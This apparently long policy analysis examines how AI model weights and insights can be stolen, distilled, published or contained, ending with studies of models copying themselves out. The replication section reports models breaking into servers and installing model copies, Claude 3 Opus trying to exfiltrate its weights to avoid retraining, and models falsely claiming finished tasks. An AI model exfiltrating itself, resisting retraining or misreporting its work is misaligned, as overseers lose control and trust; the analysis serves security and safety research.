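No public audit rates the developers on this scale, so the best evidence is informed guesses and the companies' own statements. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much lower. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people who want to give US laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. About a year after the talk, Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for instance, limits outgoing data at the network level, whereas SL4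 requires limits in the hardware.

Anthropic's own account fits that estimate. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the company designed its protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use previously unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer is currently secure against them. The report lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted the caveats to six of them without identifying which six. The redactions keep useful details from attackers but also prevent outsiders from checking how well the controls work.

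In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already been able to use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. They never reached the weights, so they could not run the models after the key stopped working. If they had been copying the weights instead, two weeks would have been enough for the five-day theft.

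The companies plan for different security levels. AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety commitments, reports that Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, and roughly SL4 only once people are largely uninvolved in AI research. AI Lab Watch's later assessment, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights against states, and that Anthropic didn't seem on track to do so before AI dramatically speeds up AI research.

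In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October 19, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had concentrated on measuring how much the security reduced productivity and had put off the matching physical security. Anthropic currently aims for its weights to be highly protected against "most attackers", and its target date for broadly hardening its internal systems is July 1, 2027. But it also considers it plausible that by early 2027 its AI could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. If both dates hold, the models most worth stealing will exist for several months before Anthropic finishes hardening those systems.

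### Research insights

A thief who fails to get the weights might still get the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A developer can keep weights, which are a file, in a few guarded places, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages, experiments and people's heads. Someone can give one away in a brief conversation or by leaving it on a screen.

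When a secret fits into a few lines of code, copying it takes practically no time, so the thief's chance of avoiding detection in the race formula is (1 − p)^0 = 1, however good the monitoring is. The developer therefore has to keep the thief from ever seeing the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, so that few people know a complete insight and each team sees only what it needs. They propose five insight security levels to match the five classes of attacker. The first two mostly extend ordinary good practice. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

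Thiergart doubts that AI companies could work under the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes, because it would reduce productivity too much. The objection is serious, since research laboratories advance partly because people overhear each other's ideas. But information does leak under the present arrangements. Attack Surface AI describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

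A stolen insight about how to train models is as impossible to take back as stolen weights, because nobody can make a rival's engineers forget it. The insight alone is worth less than the weights at first, since the thief still has to pay for training, but it may be worth more over time because it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude,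 GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation gets around the protections on weights. But it leaves the developer in a better position than theft does, because every request passes through the developer's servers. A developer that spots a distillation campaign can close the accounts, and the rival has to repeat the process for each new model. Brown and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that distilled copies also tend to fall well short of the original.

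How long distillation takes depends partly on how many accounts are used. Anthropic counts a distillation campaign as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves another model at high-risk tasks, according to rud.is. Collecting 10,000 would take one account 100 days at 100 requests a day, but 1,000 accounts could do it in one day with ten requests each. Anthropic now shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, and for its Fable 5 model it also shortens much of the text between the model's actions. In Anthropic's tests, these measures clearly reduced what a copy learned about coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. The company concedes that the measures are "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

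Noticing the activity early has not stopped it. Just Security reports that, as early as 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. At least 20 months later, CISA was still urging AI companies to take immediate steps. In terms of the margin, the detection delay was short for at least some of the activity, but the response time was long, partly because a rival that loses one set of accounts can open another.

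Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy (quoted in CyberScoop). Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made the weaker claim that it is part of the reason for Chinese models' rapid progress (quoted in Just Security). In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made much the same accusation as the agencies, but argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation.

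China's embassy dismissed the April accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese progress and especially about open-source models. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, so the dispute is over how the companies obtained the outputs.

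Even under American law, "theft" may be the wrong word for collecting a model's outputs. The Institute for Law & AI argues that ordinary outputs hardly qualify as trade secrets, since anyone with an account can get them. The stronger legal argument is that thousands of coordinated accounts let a rival learn more than a normal customer could.

When the point of no return arrives depends more on what a developer can still do than on what the copying is called. Closing a rival's accounts limits how much it learns from the next model, but can't retrieve the outputs it already has. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if a company then publishes those models. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as developers close the easier routes, so blocking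 distillation could push a determined rival towards stealing weights, which nobody can reverse.

### Whether theft alone is a point of no return

Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer can't regain exclusive control of them. The theft may also be a point of no return for preventing harm, depending on what the thief can do with the weights.

According to RAND, running a stolen model requires enough computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference for GPT-4 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 11 trillion words of its output. Thiergart notes that the thief can also remove the safety training.

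A thief who wants to run thousands of copies of a stolen model around the clock needs a data centre and skilled staff. Chips are scarce, which limits how many copies most thieves could run, and a criminal gang might manage only a few. A state with its own AI industry already has the chips and the staff, so the same theft by a state leaves defenders much less time to respond.

A stolen model also falls behind newer ones. Attack Surface AI cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. At that rate, the leading models would be at least eight times as capable as a stolen copy on those tasks after a year. This gap matters a great deal to a company that stole the model to compete. It offers less protection against a pathogen or a cyberattack, because the copy is still as capable as it was on the day of the theft, and the gap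 reduces the danger only if better models help people build defences in the meantime.

The ageing of a stolen model offers less protection if the model can do AI research, because the thief can use it to develop a successor. Suppose the original developer's models double in capability every four months, while the thief's, built with fewer chips, double every eight. After 16 months, the developer's best model is 16 times as capable as the stolen one, and the thief's is four times as capable. The thief has fallen further behind the developer but has a much more dangerous model than the one it stole.

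If the goal is to keep a thief from having a model of that strength, the point of no return in this example comes 16 months after the theft. A government that learns of the theft after four months has a year to choose and carry out a response, perhaps cutting off the thief's supply of chips. If it learns after 18 months, it is already two months too late. The example understates what the thief would need, which also includes training data, chips for experiments and people who understand the results. But several of those needs shrink if the model can do the researchers' work itself.

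Nobody has shown publicly that a stolen model could do this today. The strongest candidates are models that developers keep to themselves, some of which lack the safeguards of the public versions. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was less confident than before in its assessment of that model because its most concrete tests no longer measured increases in capability. A developer that can't measure what its best model can do will struggle to tell a government how much time it has to act after a theft.

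## Published weights and what can still contain a loose model

A developer that deliberately publishes its model's weights also loses exclusive control of them, as completely as if they had been stolen. But the developer chooses the date and announces the release, so nobody has to detect a copy leaving the network. The developer has only until that date to find out what the model can do and to decide against publication.

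The release of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 shows how short that time can be. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched the model as an online service, which it could still alter or switch off, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23 two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on the model's hacking skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The weights became public on July 27, according to Forkast. For outsiders who first saw the model at its launch, the calculation in days is:

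margin = 11 − 7 − response time = 4 − response time

A company can postpone an upload within four days, but that is barely enough time for two foreign governments to persuade it to do so. Moonshot had more time because it had the model before July 16, and a government would too if developers gave it access before the launch.

### Why nobody can recall a release

The one-terabyte file in the theft example took 50 days to copy because the intruder had to avoid attention. Downloading a published file of that size takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Within a day, people in dozens of countries can have copies, and taking down the download page does not delete them.

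The developer also loses most of its safeguards. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor requests, screen them with a second program, ban users and fix weaknesses as people find them. AISI's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, points out that a release permanently ends these options. The model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but that training is stored in the weights, which anyone who has them can change.

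In AISI's own tests of open-weight models, safeguards hardly got in the way. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, describes a pilot test of open and closed models by Tech Against Terrorism. The test found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that people had modified to stop them refusing. Some models rarely refuse even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

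Closed models have weak safeguards too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those models for every user at once, whereas Z.ai can fix only the copies of GLM-5.2 that it runs itself.

A developer that wants a lasting safeguard can try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot tried this with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking material from the training data and exercises. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), the model failed twice as often on Moonshot's own hacking test as a version trained without these precautions, but it still solved 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for the other version. Anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough chips can try to train the missing skill back in.

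### How far open models trail

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 12 days after launching it as a service. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the company's own trials, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). The licence lets people modify and redistribute the model. Only large businesses face extra conditions, such as displaying the model's name.

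American companies also publish weights, but not those of their best models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 31B in April 2026. gpt-oss-120b scored about nine points lower on the research group Epoch AI's capability index than GPT-5, the closed model that OpenAI released two days later.

The usual way to measure the lag is to find how much earlier a closed model first performed as well as a new open-weight model. AISI did this for hacking and found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require long planning, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI's tests of models from the first nine months of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

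Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October 2026. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. These estimates suggest a current lag of four to seven months, with hacking towards the upper end.

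The practical lag may be longer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. The comparison also starts from a closed model's release date. Developers have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best existing systems than they are behind the best public ones.

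### What the lag is good for

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. A closed model's results are the first sign of a dangerous new ability, and defenders then have a few months before anyone can download a similar model. The point of no return comes when that open-weight model is released.

Suppose testers need one month to recognise a new hacking ability, and hospitals need four months to replace the software it threatens. With a lag of six months, the margin is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 month. With a lag of four months, it is 4 − 1 − 4 = −1 month, and the hospitals are still replacing software when the open model comes out. Estimates of the lag differ by well over two months, which is enough to change whether the hospitals are ready in time.

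In April 2026 AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag of six to seven months held for those jumps, comparable open-weight models would have been due in October or November. AISI cautions that its measurements can't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps. In the July test, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

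Open models can already disrupt some routine security practices. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them as updates. Firefox's developers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Fixing flaws sooner doesn't prevent these attacks, because they are built from the fixes.

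The lag gives a warning only if someone tests the models. A voluntary White House scheme reviews the hacking risks of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web it reportedly does not cover open ones. Tests of closed models show roughly what will be freely available a few months later. Someone also has to test each open model before its release, because afterwards the result can't change the developer's decision.

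### The case for openness

Open weights have advantages. AISI notes that users can run a model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it without fear that the maker will change or withdraw it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its users had to wait for the company to bring it back. With the weights, they would not have needed anyone's permission to keep using it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

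Openness also spreads power. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and a government that controls those companies gains the same power. Published weights give smaller firms, universities and poorer countries an alternative. A release can't be undone, which is why a dangerous one is so worrying, but this is also the main attraction for these users, because nobody can take the model away from them.

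Defenders benefit as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, which most hospitals lack.

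Supporters of open release often argue from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If criminals can already download GLM-5.2, the marginal risk of releasing Kimi K3 depends on how much more it lets them do. This is a sensible test for a single release, because blocking a model that is no better than one already on thousands of computers would sacrifice its benefits and prevent very little harm.

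A government can't judge whether the total risk is acceptable from the marginal risk of one release, because every release raises the baseline for the next. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Three successive releases that each added six steps, as K3 did, would raise the average from step 11 to step 29, past the best closed models in the test, without any of them looking like a large change.

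The baseline also depends on who is deciding. A developer that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model next month can expect to delay access to such a model by only a month if it holds back. Governments that could bind all developers would compare the same release with nobody publishing a model that capable, which makes its marginal risk much larger.

### Restricting training and restricting use

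Once a dangerous model is loose, people can still try to limit the chips that run it and the training of stronger successors. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines when governments would lose these options. It starts from a regime that MIRI researchers had proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). MIRI favours halting development, but the analysis is also useful to people who want only to slow or steer it, since they too would need to know how chips are being used.

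Under the proposed regime, states ban training runs above a set amount of computation. They move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, where devices check that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training. States also track the production of new chips, restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade, and inspect each other. People may keep using existing models, because Barnett assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous.

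Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. This breadth matters for open weights because people keep finding ways to get more out of a published model, for instance by letting it work longer on each problem. A model that rightly passed at release might therefore deserve to fail a year later, when nobody can withdraw it.

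The regime concentrates on training because a large industrial site is much easier for an inspector to find than a model that could run in a cupboard. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on two servers with eight chips each, assuming 140 gigabytes of memory per chip.

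Restricting use also requires inspectors to monitor every place where a model runs, since a single unmonitored copy defeats the purpose. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights in a few well-guarded data centres from the start, which is impossible if they are published. Users can also avoid having one suspicious site by spreading the work. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes networks such as Petals and Bittensor that split a single request among computers in different places. Many recent models also use only a small part of their weights at each step (in Kimi K3.1 Pro, 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, or about 4%), which reduces the traffic that might reveal such a network.

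*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett also worked on, lists ways to limit the spread of models, including better security, access for selected users only, models that run only on particular hardware, and models that resist retraining. All of these require action before the weights get out.

### Why deletion can't be verified

Barnett argues that if a company trained a dangerous model, deleting it would not resolve the problem, because rival states could not verify that every copy was gone.

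Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training produces many copies of a model's weights, because the developer runs parts of the job on many machines at once and regularly saves the weights so that it can resume after a fault. Tamper-proof records of every saved copy would help verify deletion, but someone might still extract weights from a chip by measuring physical traces such as its power use. The developer would have the best opportunity to do this and perhaps the strongest motive, since the model it is supposed to destroy could be very valuable.

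For states that don't trust each other, the point of no return may therefore come as soon as training produces the dangerous model, before anyone has published or stolen it. From then on they have to monitor how the developer uses its chips and watch for copies leaving its network, and a copy may have left before they began. A company worried only about its own conduct can still delete every copy it knows about and be fairly confident that none remain, even if it can't prove this to anyone else.

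### How reversible each loss would be

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI and grades how hard each would be to undo:

| Grade | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods of building AI, or gains from running models longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can operate without people |
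| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways of cheating the chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Everything in the top row involves knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. The middle row includes physical things such as chips and factories, which governments could in principle find and seize. The reversible losses are mostly political, although an election or a treaty that restores the will to act can't bring back a model that got out in the meantime.

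The grades are Barnett's own judgements, and some are debatable. Barnett grades losing track of existing chips as "difficult" in the table, but writes in the text that a wide spread of chips might be effectively irreversible. Methods for training across many small sites are in the middle row, even though they are also knowledge and companies publish them. This is probably because governments can counter these methods even if people know them, for example by limiting the memory of unmonitored computers or by looking for telltale data traffic.

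Barnett also marks which developments cause or worsen others. For instance, algorithmic progress makes training across small sites more dangerous and can lead directly to a dangerous model.

### Chips in more places

Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett therefore thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Smuggled chips leave no reliable records, and states that expect a ban might stockpile chips in advance. Armed forces may refuse to open their data centres to inspectors.

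The share of chips authorities can track is a misleading measure of success, because even a small untracked share can be enough for a hidden project. If the world had ten million AI chips and authorities tracked 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 100,000 chips, enough for the largest training run in Barnett's range. At 16 chips per copy, those chips could run 6,250 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Barnett cites a March 2026 criminal case in which a technology company's co-founder is charged with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Even at an assumed $50,000 per chip, that would be 50,000 chips.

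Barnett's remedies include making chips report their location and favouring remote rental of computing power over chip sales to small buyers. Renting would let many people use AI while keeping the hardware in a few large, visible places. It would also make those people dependent on the few companies that own the hardware, which is the concentration of power that supporters of open weights want to avoid. When anyone can own the chips and run the weights, no small group controls them, so they are hard both to monopolise and to contain.

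### Fewer chips for the same result

Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the computing power needed for a given capability, works against the regime even if no chip ever goes missing. A training run that needs a huge, conspicuous data centre today will fit into a smaller one later. The published estimates of how fast this happens differ enormously:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for an improvement of two to six times a year. That study's central figure, about three times, is the low end of Barnett's range.
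- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at six times a year, with results from one to 50 times depending on the method.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, offers a best guess of ten times and an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is the source of Barnett's high end.

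The MIRI estimate measures how fast the computation needed to reach a given level falls once other developers have reached it, which is the relevant quantity for containment. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least computation. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year. The figure of 60 is an average across levels, using weights that the author, Aaron Scher, chose. His own forecast for the following year was about 20.

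Ho explains that nobody can yet estimate this progress much more accurately, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, tests become too easy before they can show a long trend, and some calculations assume that all developers have equally good methods. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including the outputs of stronger models. If so, halting the development of stronger models would slow progress somewhat, though developers could still learn from the open models already published.

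To see what the estimates imply, take a training run that needs 10,000 chips today and ask when it will need only ten, a thousandth as many. If the number falls by a factor r every year, the answer is:

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(r)

This gives 3 ÷ 0.477 = 6.3 years at a factor of three per year, and 3 ÷ 1 = 3 years at a factor of ten per year.

| Improvement per year | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 10 chips are enough |
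|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 60 times | 167 | 3 | fewer than 1 | 1.7 |

These figures leave out improvements in the chips. If chips also became 1.4 times as fast each year, roughly the pace of Moore's law, the waits at three and ten times would shorten to 4.8 and 2.6 years.

The main reason to expect longer waits is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of progress might have made very small runs only 20 times as efficient, compared with thousands of times for large ones. But those very small runs use only about 10^16 calculations. Ten chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 calculations a second would finish one in a few seconds. In 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10^22 calculations, which is well into the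 range where the gains were large. From the same research, Ho derives an efficiency improvement of 2.23 times a year for runs of about 10^23 calculations. At that rate, the number of chips needed would take 8.6 years to fall from 10,000 to ten.

A regime could respond by monitoring ever smaller groups of chips. Suppose governments recognise the danger immediately but need two years to agree on a treaty and start monitoring every site with more than 1,000 chips. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous run falls threefold each year, it reaches 1,000 after about 25 months, leaving a margin of 25 − 0 − 24 = 1 month. If it falls tenfold each year, it reaches 1,000 after 12 months, and the margin is 12 − 0 − 24 = −12 months. Lowering the limit to 100 chips would add another 25 months in the slower case and 12 in the faster one, but inspectors would have to visit many more universities, hospitals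 and small companies.

The regime's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline, and they would have to stay in force for as long as the regime does. They would be much harder to enforce if AI models could do the research, because inspectors can interview scientists about their work but can't interview every copy of a model running on someone's servers.

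## Models that copy themselves out

A sufficiently capable model could do the thief's work itself. If it copied its own weights out of the developer's systems, it would have one file on one outside machine. To spread further it would need autonomous replication, which means obtaining computers, installing copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. In the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, researchers broke this down into four capabilities. The model has to get hold of the weights, find computers or the money to rent them, install working copies, and survive people's attempts to remove them. Each stage leaves traces, but different people see them:

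| Stage | What someone could see | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | A very large file leaving the network | The developer's security staff |
| Finding computers and money | New accounts with false identities, odd payments, break-ins | Cloud and payment companies, owners of hacked servers |
| Installing copies | Large incoming transfers, chips that are suddenly busy, unfamiliar software running a model | Whoever owns or hosts the machine |
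| Surviving removal | Copies that return after deletion, traffic between infected machines | Incident responders, network operators |

Once a model's weights have been copied out, the developer may see nothing more of it. If the weights were already public, there is no theft to detect either. A cloud company might close an account over a forged identity card, and a university might find an intruder on one of its servers, without either suspecting that the same model was responsible. To recognise that a model is spreading, someone has to compare reports from many victims.

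Agents can also harm outside systems without copying themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on other companies' computers but ran on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could stop them by ending its tests.

### Testing the parts

*RepliBench* consists of 86 tasks in 20 families, each covering one component of replication. In one family, the model opens an account with a cloud provider. In another, it tries to get a set of weights past security of varying strength and onto a different server. The family that sounds hardest requires the model to install a working copy of itself on a network of machines, and the copy must then do the same. The researchers used simulated banks and cloud providers where they could.

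The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest variants counted. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the score is 1 − (1 − q)^10, so a model could reach 50% by succeeding about once in 15 tries. Failures have no consequences in a test, but outside a test, each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice.

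The 2025 models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They never passed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching identity card, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get past realistic protections on model weights. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, so the scores may understate what they could do. The AI Security Institute cautioned that a model probably can't replicate if it can't do the individual tasks, but that it might still fail to combine them even if it can do each one.

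### From 6% to 81%

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested several parts in sequence. The team, from the research group Palisade, told each model to break into a server, copy a language model onto it and get that copy running. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. These are the results for six of the ten models, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

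| Model | Released | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Refusals greatly reduced some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, which helped hold its success rate over all runs to 15%. Opus 4.6 refused only four times.

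Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight Qwen model that the researchers had supplied. The 81% is therefore also not a rate of self-replication, although the Qwen models did copy themselves. Opus 4.6 showed that it could break into a weak server and install a model there, but this is little evidence of whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

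Nearly all of Claude's improvement was in the steps after breaking into the server. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights to it in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36. Installing software on an unfamiliar machine is ordinary work that customers pay for, so models will probably keep getting better at it whether or not anyone wants them to replicate.

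In a separate trial, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

The test environment left out much of what would make this difficult in practice:

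- Each server had one easy flaw and none of the usual defences, such as firewalls or intrusion detection.
- The login details that the model needed were stored where real websites rarely keep them.
- The model knew which server to attack and did not have to search the internet for one.
- Every target had suitable chips and enough disk space, which few internet-facing servers have.

Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, vulnerable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The models also didn't have to earn money, and nobody tried to remove the copies, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether copies would survive.

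Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, nevertheless warned that it would soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of machines worldwide. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also cites Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly's objection is strong against the success rates themselves but weaker against the trend, because models released nine months apart differed by 75 percentage points on the same easy test.

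### Who would start it, and what developers' rules require

A model that can replicate may never try to. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Researchers have provoked attempts under special conditions. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% of control trials.

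People could also release a replicating model on purpose. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals automating familiar attacks than about an AI acting out of control on its own. A criminal can start with an open-weight model and remove its tendency to refuse, and then has only the later stages left to solve.

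Both leading American developers had relaxed their rules on replication by May 2026. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it formally tracks to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release. The controls OpenAI introduced after the summer's break-ins focus on containing agents. This is defensible for closed models, which must get out before they can spread, but containment offers no protection once the weights are elsewhere.

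### Large models and small ones

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Hintze argues that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because the model is so big and expensive to run. Air and colleagues are less confident, because their models set up each copy somewhat differently, and because large transfers and heavy chip use are routine at companies that work with AI.

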